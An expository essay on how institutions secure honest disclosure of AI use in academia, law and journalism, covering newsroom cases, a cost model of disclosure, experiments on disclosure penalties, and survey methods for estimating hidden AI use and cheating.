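# Norms versus detection in keeping people honest about AI-assisted work

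## What honesty about AI assistance means, and two ways to secure it

Students, researchers, lawyers and journalists now commonly use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text on request. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the finished work came from the software, so universities, journals, courts and newsrooms increasingly ask for disclosure, a statement in which the person responsible for the work says whether and how they used AI.

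Institutions have two main ways to get honest answers about AI use. They can rely on norms, such as honor codes, signed pledges and disclosure rules, and mostly take people at their word. Or they can rely on detection, using software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, markers hidden in documents, and checks on whether cited sources exist. Which works better depends partly on what counts as dishonesty, and people who argue about AI and cheating often have different offences in mind.

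### What each credential vouches for

A university that grants a degree vouches that the holder did the learning, and it relies on coursework as evidence. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* describes the finished essay as long-standing but imperfect evidence that a student did the thinking behind it, since students could always plagiarize or hire someone to write it.

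Anyone named as an author on a published paper both claims credit and accepts liability for it. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions that every author must meet: a substantial contribution to the study's design or data, a hand in drafting or critically reviewing the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to answer for the whole. Critical review satisfies the second condition, so an author need not have written any of the text.

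A lawyer's signature on a court filing has an even narrower meaning and does not certify who drafted the document. Under Illinois Rule 137, which the Illinois Supreme Court's *ISC AI Policy Bench Card* (2024) reproduces for judges, the signature certifies that the lawyer has read the document and believes, after reasonable inquiry, that it is well grounded in fact and warranted by law.

The purpose of a byline is to identify who wrote the story. A North Carolina editor told Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, that his paper's rule was "you either wrote it or you didn't". Some reporters think that by signing a story they also vouch for everything that appears with it. According to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), journalists at two Ohio newspapers announced that they would withhold their names for 14 days from stories they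 had written themselves, because the owner had added a chatbot's summaries to the papers' websites without the human review its own standards require. The union reports that in one October case the chatbot replaced a murder suspect's name with the reporter's.

So the same AI draft, read and verified by a human, can leave a lawyer's signature true and make a reporter's byline false.

### Four faults

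People tend to use "cheating with AI" for four different faults, each of which can occur without the others. Banned use is using AI where a rule prohibits it. Undisclosed use is failing to disclose AI use when a rule requires it. Submitting unchecked output is passing on what the software produced without verifying it. False credit is claiming or receiving credit for work one did not do.

In August 2026, the Financial Times put a notice on an opinion piece by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, and the paper prohibits AI in the writing process. The banned use was the only recorded problem. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, records no factual error in the column and no doubt that the argument was his. In an even milder case, the Australian site Crikey took down four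 articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, after she confirmed using ChatGPT for proofreading, subheadings and some phrasing. Crikey prohibits AI, so she broke a rule, but its editor admitted that nobody had sent her the guidelines before she submitted, and it is hard to see what she was dishonest about.

Failing to disclose AI use can be an offense even when the work is otherwise sound. For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, allowed authors to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for anything from grammar to research ideas, but required them to disclose any such use or face rejection. An author who ran an experiment suggested by a model and reported it accurately, but didn't mention the model, would have broken only the disclosure rule. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that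 journals may in some circumstances treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct.

Whether someone has been honest about AI assistance depends partly on the rule in force. When the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal and readers learned of it only afterwards, the paper defended him by saying the opinion was genuinely his. Tobitt notes that the Journal had published no guidelines on AI for outside contributors. Readers may well feel misled, but their complaint is better directed at the Journal for having no published rule than at Druckenmiller, who didn't break one.

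Marie Claire Australia published unchecked AI output but committed none of the other faults. Its July 2026 film article still contained a chatbot's comment that one phrase now landed more naturally than another. The publisher said the reporter had used AI to refine the text, which company policy allowed, but apparently nobody had read the result carefully. At the Sacramento Bee, by contrast, reporters did review an AI-made version of their own work but missed a sentence that ran together the experiences of different women who had accused a politician, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review. (The paper's owner, McClatchy, says the line was merely unclear.) Missing such a sentence is an ordinary mistake, though the use of AI created the occasion for it.

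The Bee is also an example of false credit separated from the other three faults, though its reporters refused the credit. McClatchy permits its AI tool, labels the resulting articles as AI-assisted and has reporters review them, so the other three faults need not arise. More than 30 staff members still told management that they would withhold their bylines, as TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reported. They did not want their names on "stories we did not actually write", according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles*. The person credited need not be the one at fault. In 2026, Cleveland.com ran a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had never seen it. False credit also occurs without AI, as when a student pays a classmate to write an essay.

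These faults often occur together. The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 over an article with invented quotations. Its editor said the journalist had broken two rules, that AI may not write articles and that journalists must process whatever the tools return.

### Some hard cases

*A researcher has a paper translated by AI.* Even strict venues tend to accept this. The International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) insists that humans write papers, but allows AI to help with translation if a human answers for the accuracy of the text. Venues differ on whether the researcher must disclose it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose translation, but only encourages them to disclose editing for readability. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, does not require authors to declare AI used only for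 writing, editing or formatting, which would probably cover translation. Credit is a minor concern, because ICMJE already classes language editing and writing assistance as help that does not by itself earn authorship. The main risk is unchecked output, since a researcher whose English is too weak to write the paper may not notice that the translation has turned a tentative finding into a firm one.

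*A student takes only an outline from AI.* How much this matters depends almost entirely on the assignment. Tulane University lists outlining among the uses that some courses allow, some prohibit and some leave in a gray area. If the task was to learn how to build an argument, the student has skipped the main work, even if they write every sentence themselves. If the task was to report on a lab experiment, they have lost very little. Rules for researchers also vary. ICLR only recommends that authors disclose an AI-suggested structure for a paper. The *Intro LLM Policy* of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), however, prohibits asking a model to outline a peer review, probably because a review is useful only if it is the reviewer's own judgment.

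In Illinois, a lawyer who files an AI draft after checking every citation has probably done nothing wrong. The state's Supreme Court authorizes AI use that meets legal and ethical standards, and its policy is that courts should not require disclosure in a pleading, the document in which a party sets out its case. *AI Task Force’s great work has Illinois Courts on leading edge* (Theis, Goffinet and Jakeway, 2025) explains that spell check and legal research software already run on AI, so people can't always separate AI from non-AI work, and that the signature rule already deals with invented material. However, some courts require a certification, a signed statement about AI use or about the checking of a filing, and saying nothing there would be undisclosed use. The lawyer could also have confirmed that every case exists without confirming that the cases support the argument or that the facts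 are right, which the signature also covers.

In 2026, an AI tool summarized the views of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre and presented the summary as a quotation, which The New York Times printed. In an editors' note quoted by CJR, the paper faulted the reporter for not checking the tool's output but did not object to the tool. Ars Technica retracted an article over AI-made quotations, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Disclosing the AI assistance would not have fixed either article, because the false quotations would still have been there. A reporter who believes such quotations are real is at fault for not checking them, but is not lying. It is different when the writer knows they are false. A journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts on the blog of Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper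 executive. Vandermeersch said he had noticed AI-made quotations in two of the posts late in 2025 and had not corrected them.

### Norms, detection and responsibility for content

A norm-based regime relies on rules people accept, signed promises and peer expectations, with little checking. A familiar example is the honor code, a community's written promise of honesty. Such a regime needs almost no evidence, but people must know the rule (Tarnawsky did not), be willing to follow it when honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and remember accurately what the AI did. The last is harder than it sounds. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did creative writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI, or in a mixture. A week later, they often misjudged which ideas and sentences had been their own, with the most errors in the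 mixed condition. The tasks were not academic papers, and researchers may keep better track of their own arguments, but a sincere disclosure written at the end of a long project can still be wrong.

In a detection-based regime, the institution looks for evidence of AI use and punishes the people it catches. This assumes that some people will cheat if nobody looks, and that the risk of discovery will restrain them. It also assumes that AI use leaves a trace in the finished work, and that the trace indicates an offence. The last assumption can fail. Pangram, a detector that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it, marked Hausmann's column as 79% AI and Druckenmiller's as 100%, but only Hausmann's had broken its newspaper's rules. A detector has no access to the rules, to any permission the writer had, or to whatever checking the writer did. The student who took an outline from AI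 and wrote the essay unaided would very likely pass the detector.

Detectors also make mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all submitted texts that are AI-written, which does not depend on the detector. A teacher cannot work out from a low false positive rate alone how likely it is that a flagged student used AI. If hardly anyone in the class used AI, most of the flags may fall on honest students even when the detector seldom errs, because there are so many more of them. All three terms also require each text to be either human-written or AI-written, and Hausmann's column, his own draft shortened by software, does not fit comfortably in either class.

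A third option is to hold people responsible for the content however it was produced. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, does this. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that authors who sign a paper take full responsibility for its contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as Research Information reported. Authors receive a one-year ban if there is clear proof that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples of such proof include references to works that do not exist and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. The Next Web points out that this avoids the much harder question of whether to permit AI writing at all. This approach also combines easily with a disclosure rule, and ICLR had both for 2026.

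This option doesn't require people to admit using AI, or anyone to guess who wrote what. It does assume that people can check their work and will if they bear the consequences, and that errors are visible to someone who looks. Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

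Making people responsible for content protects some credentials more than others. That responsibility covers nearly everything a signature on a court filing certifies, and much of what a paper's authors vouch for, though not their claim to have made the intellectual contribution. It covers very little of what a degree certifies, because an essay can be accurate in every line without showing that the student learned anything. Tulane University recommends that teachers have students explain and defend what they submit, in a short conversation about why they chose a source or where the hardest thinking happened. It acknowledges that a professor can do this fairly easily with five graduate students but would need more planning and administrative support to do it with 80 undergraduates.

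## Why people disclose AI use or hide it

Asking students to defend an essay in person makes it hard for them to hide how they wrote it. Most rules about AI rely more on people to be honest, since they know roughly what the software did and decide whether to disclose it.

### A simple model of the choice

People who admit using AI may lose trust, credit or ratings. Call this loss, the disclosure penalty, D. People who hide their AI use avoid that loss but take on two other costs. One is the discomfort of concealing something, m, which they feel even if nobody finds out. The other is the risk of punishment: the chance of being caught, p, times the sanction, F. Someone who weighs only these costs will disclose when

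D < m + pF

Suppose D is 10, m is 2 and F is 100. The expected downside of hiding AI use is then 2 + 100p, so disclosing is better only if p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 8%. If D falls to 3, p need only exceed 1%. In general, p must exceed (D − m) / F. The numbers are illustrative, since trust, guilt and a rejected paper have no common unit, but they show how much each term can change the result.

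| Situation | D | m | F | Honesty pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 100 | 8% |
| Smaller disclosure penalty | 3 | 2 | 100 | 1% |
| Greater discomfort in concealing | 10 | 6 | 100 | 4% |
| Double the sanction | 10 | 2 | 200 | 4% |
| Penalty no larger than the discomfort | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0% |
| Ban on AI, so that admitting use brings the sanction | 100 | 2 | 100 | 98% |

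A rule can change any of the four terms. A journal that promises not to hold AI use against its authors lowers D. Honor pledges target m, detectors and citation checks raise p, and ICLR's threat to reject papers with undisclosed use supplies F. Some rules change several terms at once. Under a ban, disclosing AI use means admitting a violation, so almost nobody who has broken the ban has a reason to disclose unless they are nearly certain to be caught.

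The model assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who disclose are never punished. If they still face a chance q of wrongful punishment, their expected loss is D + qF, and only the gap between p and q deters hiding. At the starting numbers, a detector that catches 10% of concealers is enough to make disclosing the better choice. If the same detector also gets 3% of honest disclosers punished, the expected loss is 13 from disclosing and 12 from hiding. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) points out that disclosure can reduce this risk, because authors who described their AI use in advance have evidence to show when a detector flags them wrongly. It also notes that disclosing AI translation may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker, which reviewers may hold against them.

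People can also avoid choosing between disclosing and hiding AI use by using AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them an evaluator's feedback would decide who got better-paid work afterwards. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched their answers to match the AI. The second group switched less often (26.2% of the time against 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). They held back even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to predict accuracy on the same AI-assisted job, where following good advice should have counted in their favor.

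Their fear was realistic. Almog had returning workers act as evaluators and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. These evaluators marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. A rule that makes AI use visible may therefore also reduce it. A teacher might welcome that, but the employer in Almog's study got worse work as a result.

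### How large the disclosure penalty is

The best-known evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying AI had only proofread or a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop.

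In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examine why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They showed 94 people a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed a worker. They told some that ChatGPT had drafted it and told the rest nothing about how it was written. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a moderate gap of 0.46 standard deviations. The ratings fit a sequence in which AI use makes the director seem atypical, then less committed and less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. Many people think a manager owes it to a worker to write a dismissal letter personally, so the effect might be smaller for other tasks. If trust falls partly because AI use seems unusual, the effect should also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

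In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people to test how using AI affects judgments of a person's competence and motivation. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent.

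The other two experiments suggest that the penalty depends on who is judging and what the task is. In one, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, and their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the other, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, and AI users were judged slightly more favorably. All of these participants judged strangers from a short description, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person.

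Two studies of software engineers also suggest that people's own use of AI affects how they judge others for using it. *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) notes that this penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, in a company where only 41% had.

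Butler and colleagues then ran their own test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with labels that varied at random. Across 1,788 reviews, a note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to judged competence (a gap of 0.07 standard deviations), and the results rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. The engineers did rate identical code lower when the label described the author as junior, so the test could detect bias. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label, so some may have missed it.

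Outside these specialist settings, the penalty seems to persist. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious family doctors as less warm and less competent when the doctors advertised their use of AI, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty among 547 people both for messages that AI had written and for messages it had only helped with. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small experiment with news labels, trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed.

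Increasingly, an AI system may also judge the work. ICLR 2027 requires every paper to include a section on AI use, and AI models now help with reviewing at several conferences. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) rewrote only that section in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions to describe different levels of AI use, then collected 23,652 reviews of the versions from six AI reviewers. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to scores, with gaps between −0.07 and +0.13 on a ten-point scale. All six reviewers scored papers lower, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the section said that AI had done all the work. Three also gave significantly lower scores when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step.

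Even small penalties can matter for papers near the acceptance line. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top-rated 27.4% of papers, with one of these three reviewers deciding alone. If a single accepted paper disclosed the use of an agent, its risk of rejection rose by 8 to 18 percentage points more than it would have from a second reading alone.

Leysen and colleagues regard this as bias, because the papers were otherwise identical and the reviewers had not checked any code or data. A reviewer could answer that when nobody has checked the code, it is reasonable to care who ran it. Of the statements describing AI use, only the one saying that AI had done everything did not say the authors took responsibility, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to that omission. Either way, the penalty rises with the amount the AI did, so the people who used AI most have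 the strongest reason to understate it. Real disclosure statements make this easy to do. One that Leysen and colleagues read said only that AI had helped to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean anything from fixing grammar to shaping the research.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They asked 69 people with machine-learning training to rate abstracts written by humans, generated by a language model, or written by humans and edited by a model. Half knew which was which, and the other half had to guess. Those who knew generally gave higher ratings, and when they saw all three versions side by side, 55% chose the one edited by AI. Those who had to guess had no significant preference.

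This result is weaker evidence against a penalty than it looks. Akpinar and colleagues tested each average rating against the neutral point of the scale, which does not establish that the two groups differed from each other. Trust rose most for human-written and AI-edited abstracts and barely changed for fully AI-generated ones. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in the human-written abstracts averaged 0.78 when readers knew who wrote them and 0.38 when they guessed. So participants seem to have liked being told who wrote the text, whatever the answer was. The disclosure also came from the researchers and concerned other people's papers, so nobody had to admit to using AI.

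Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much readers already suspect AI use when nobody discloses it. The people who read the dismissal letter without any mention of ChatGPT had no particular reason to suspect it. Akpinar's guessers were asked outright whether a model was involved, and on average they thought it likely for every kind of abstract, including the human-written ones. Once readers suspect everybody, staying silent no longer protects a writer's reputation, and D shrinks even if nobody thinks any better of AI.

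Institutions could also lower D directly, but few try. For *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, Li (2026) read 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies, and found that only the publisher Wiley said that disclosed AI use is not grounds for rejection. This statement appears in Wiley's guidelines for authors but not in its instructions to reviewers. Wiley also has authors disclose in the cover letter, which only editors see. That protects authors from reviewers' prejudices, but readers never learn how the paper was made. Leysen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI reviewers, in which the conference collects the statements but does not pass them on.

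### Whether silence gives people away

If readers treated silence as an admission, people would gain nothing by hiding AI use. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made a similar argument about product quality in separate 1981 papers. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes it, buyers assume the worst about a firm that does not disclose its quality, so firms disclose it.

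Suppose that authors' reliance on AI is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that readers prefer less of it. If everyone stays silent, readers assume the average, 50%. Every author below 50% then gains by proving their true figure. That leaves silent only the authors between 50% and 100%, so readers now assume 75% of anyone who says nothing, and the authors between 50% and 75% have a reason to speak up too. The process continues until only authors who relied on AI completely are still silent, and readers know it. Economists call this unraveling. It needs several premises:

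- Readers notice when someone says nothing, and know that the person could have spoken.
- Readers agree about which answer is better, and authors want their good opinion.
- Authors know how much the AI contributed.
- Disclosing costs nothing.
- Authors can stay silent but cannot lie, because readers can verify what they say.

The premise about lying fails most clearly for AI use. An author who used AI for everything can write "no AI used" as easily as one who used none, and most readers can't tell them apart. Readers who understand this have little reason to trust the statement, so honest authors gain little by making it, and saying nothing looks no worse. Some writers could offer evidence, such as a document's version history, but keeping one takes effort, and it doesn't show what they had open in another window.

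The other premises are shaky too. Most of the experiments above show that disclosing has drawbacks. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theory paper about managers who report to investors, proves that full disclosure is a possible outcome only if what managers gain by disclosing always covers the cost. The memory experiment described by Ahmetoglu and colleagues showed that authors do not always know what the AI contributed. Readers also disagree about what is better. Akpinar and colleagues grouped their participants and found that about 39% strongly favored disclosure, while about 35% were AI enthusiasts who tended to reject the idea that authors should always disclose.

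*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) notes that unraveling, in which everyone ends up disclosing because silence looks like bad news, is often incomplete in practice. When nutrition labels are voluntary, producers with something good to report tend to use them and the others often do not. For AI in research, the process has hardly begun. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reported that researchers at Peking University found only 76 of more than 75,000 papers disclosed AI writing tools. With so few papers disclosing, a paper without a disclosure does not stand out.

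A compulsory section like ICLR's removes the option of saying nothing. Of the 160 such sections that Leysen and colleagues read, none reported using no AI. But authors can still lie, so the temptation shifts from hiding AI use altogether to understating it. *Random Disclosure Costs* offers a partial solution. In a version of its model where managers can also make unverified statements at a cost, there is always an outcome in which everyone reveals the truth, though there may be others in which some stay silent. For AI use, the cost of a false statement would have to come from people's consciences or the chance of catching them.

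### Whether the risk of being caught deters people

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other choices, by comparing the gain with the expected punishment. In the model above, the expected punishment is pF, so a 1% chance of losing 800 deters as well as an 8% chance of losing 100. Catching people takes far more work than announcing a harsher penalty, so this suggests setting F very high and checking rarely.

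Later evidence mostly goes against that advice. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. Becker himself noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought so, and he explained it by saying that offenders enjoy risk. Simpler explanations are that people often don't know what the penalty is and that they give little weight to things that may happen much later. Harsh penalties can also lower p, because a professor who thinks expulsion is excessive for an AI-written paragraph may not report it.

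These findings may not fully apply to AI use, because they come from research on policing and prisons. Nagin's strongest evidence concerns visible police, who discourage crimes before they happen. The closest equivalent in a university is a supervised exam, while running a detector on finished essays is more like investigating a crime afterwards. Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research showing that students overestimate how well teachers can spot AI-written work. This belief can keep students honest for a while, but it will probably fade as they see classmates get away with it.

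Being caught hiding AI use damages trust even without a formal penalty. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell most when people used AI without saying so and others found out. They suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if organizations enforce it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, so that F is 20 while D is still 10 and m is 2, honesty is the better choice only when the chance of being caught exceeds 40%. Below that, a person can sensibly hide AI use even while believing that exposure would be worse than disclosure. Strict enforcement with a detector also raises q, the chance of punishing people who were honest.

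### Whether policing weakens the motive to be honest

So far the model has treated m as fixed, but checking up on people might change it. The classic evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a small fine for lateness. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine. One reading is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

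If policing AI use has the same effect, it does the most harm where m is already high. Someone whose discomfort in concealing is 12 and whose disclosure penalty is 10 discloses without any checks. If the institution brings in a detector that catches 2% of concealers, and the implied suspicion halves this person's discomfort to 6, the total burden of hiding falls to 6 + 2 = 8. That is less than 10, so the person now conceals. The effect is minor for someone whose discomfort starts at 2. Even if policing removed that discomfort entirely, the chance of being caught would only need to rise from 8% to 10% for this person to disclose.

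There are good reasons to be cautious about the Haifa result. The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation. Parents had not known how the centers might react to lateness, and they learned from the fine that nothing very bad would happen. In that case the parents' morals stayed the same and their estimate of F fell. Late pickup also involves no deception. A student can't pay in advance for undisclosed use and keep a clean record, so a failed course or a rejected paper is much less like a price. Checks may even protect m, since people who disclose honestly and suffer for it are likely to resent watching others hide their AI use without consequence.

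Institutions can also make people less honest through moral pressure alone. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe research on "AI guilt", the discomfort some people feel about using AI for work that they think should take human effort. Students who felt more of this guilt were less willing to report their AI use. Guilt about using AI makes admitting the use more painful, which adds to D, whereas discomfort about hiding the use makes people disclose it. A teacher who tells a class that using AI is shameful may therefore get fewer disclosures than one who says that using it is fine but concealing it is not.

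## How far self-reports of AI use and cheating can be trusted

Most published figures on AI and cheating are self-reports, usually collected anonymously. Anonymity removes the risk of punishment and most of the loss of trust, so people should be more honest in a survey than on a disclosure form attached to an essay. They may still dislike admitting AI use to a researcher, or to themselves. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas point out in *Underreporting of AI use* that such estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Part of that difference comes from how researchers ask.

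### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people directly, and the wording of the question matters. Victor Lee and Denise Pope, who survey American high-school students, told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that they ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, rather than asking students whether they cheat. Pope finds students surprisingly honest, and thinks that any error would be underreporting.

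A list experiment hides whether a sensitive statement applies to any one person. Researchers randomly split people into two groups and show both the same harmless statements, but add the sensitive one for the second group. Each person reports only how many statements apply to them. Suppose the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.3. The harmless statements should contribute 1.8 in both groups, so the extra 0.5 comes from the sensitive one. That statement adds one to the count of each person it applies to, so it applies to about 50% of people.

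Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The harmless statements were about things like getting a top mark or planning to take summer courses. Students said an average of 1.82 statements applied to them when the list left out the sensitive one, and 2.06 when it included having cheated with ChatGPT. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated this way. When students who saw the shorter list were asked directly, only 9.6% said they had.

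The calculation assumes that the groups are alike, that people count honestly, and that the sensitive statement does not change how they respond to the others. Honest counting is hardest for someone to whom every statement applies, because reporting the maximum reveals that the sensitive one does. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one statement that most students would reject and one that most would accept. Fewer than 9% of the counts were at either extreme.

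The main drawback of the list method is imprecision. The 23.7% estimate has a margin of error from about 10% to 37%, compared with about 7% to 12% for direct answers. Results for small groups can be meaningless. The differences that Nguyen and Goto report imply that an impossible minus 10% or so of women in their first two years had cheated, so their finding that men cheated more than three times as often as women deserves little weight. The method also made no difference for future cheating, as about 22% of students said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT whether they were asked directly or through a list.

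Another way to protect people is randomized response. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 58% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points. The other 8 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true figure is about 16%. Reiter and colleagues used a technique of this kind in *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (2025). According to Contractor and Reyes's *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), they estimated that 16% of students had used AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it, while 69% had used it for university work of some kind. Imas doubts that such techniques work well for AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), he says they help when people fear others' disapproval, but help less when people do not want to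 admit something to themselves.

### Students' answers about themselves and about others

Ling, Kale and Imas used a different indirect method, asking 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their peers' AI use as well as their own. About 60% said they used AI, but the figure was about 90% when the question was about their peers. Students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other students was four to five days.

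The researchers then described the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90%, though he says nobody can be sure without seeing what students do on their computers. He has also noticed ChatGPT open on students' laptops during his classes.

Another possible explanation, from The Hechinger Report, is that students overestimate how common AI use is because it is easy to see on campus, just as they tend to overestimate how much their classmates drink. The second survey cannot show which explanation is right, because its 98 students were guessing at other people's motives. One of them thought that a small group of heavy users had misled everyone else.

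The wording of the question about peers may also explain some of the gap. The Hechinger Report describes it as a question about the average student, and Imas as one about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and everyone in an honest, well-informed class would say so. On that reading, 90% is the share of students who think AI use is typical, not an estimate of how many use it. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* argues that the two figures should match because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population. But they should match only if students were estimating a percentage or thinking of a peer picked at random.

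We can assume that the true rate of AI use lies between 60% and 90% only under certain conditions. For 60% to be a lower limit, nobody may claim AI use that did not happen. Imas expects this condition to fail in workplaces that encourage AI, where employees may exaggerate their use. For 90% to be an upper limit, students must not underestimate their peers' AI use, which they could do if the shame that makes people hide it from researchers also makes them hide it from friends. Both questions must also cover the same behavior, and the people who answered must resemble those who did not.

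In a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont, how accurately students judged their peers' AI use depended on what counted as regular use. Contractor and Reyes found that students thought, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. This was close to the 62.0% of the same respondents who used AI at least a few times a month. But if any use that semester counts as regular, students underestimated their peers by 18 points, since 82.7% of the full sample had used AI. If only use at least a few times a week counts, they overestimated by 28 points, since the share was 36.9%.

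The gap between students' reports of their own AI use and their estimates of their peers' use also depends on the task. Contractor and Reyes cite a Dartmouth survey in which 66.4% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and believed that 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. Students may be hiding the use they are most ashamed of, or they may be overestimating how often others do something they rarely see. Either way, a dean can learn very little from these figures about how many students frequently use AI to draft essays.

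Mistaken beliefs about peers can still affect behavior. In the Dartmouth survey, 39.9% of students felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many others did. More than 25 years ago, colleges similarly began to worry that warnings about binge drinking encouraged it. Many switched to publicizing how moderately most students drank, and some public health officials say reported heavy drinking then fell. A university that announces that 90% of its students use AI could likewise make honest students feel they are falling behind.

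### What student surveys counted as cheating

Many students admitted to cheating before ChatGPT existed. *AI Doesn't Drive Student Cheating. It Just Hitches a Ride* (Sarat, 2026) cites research on 70,000 American high-school students, published in 2020, in which 64% admitted cheating on a test and 58% admitted plagiarism. About 95% admitted to some form of cheating when copying homework was included. In another 2020 study, 32% of 840 undergraduates had cheated on an exam. In 2024, 47% of the 850 seniors surveyed by Harvard's student newspaper said they had cheated.

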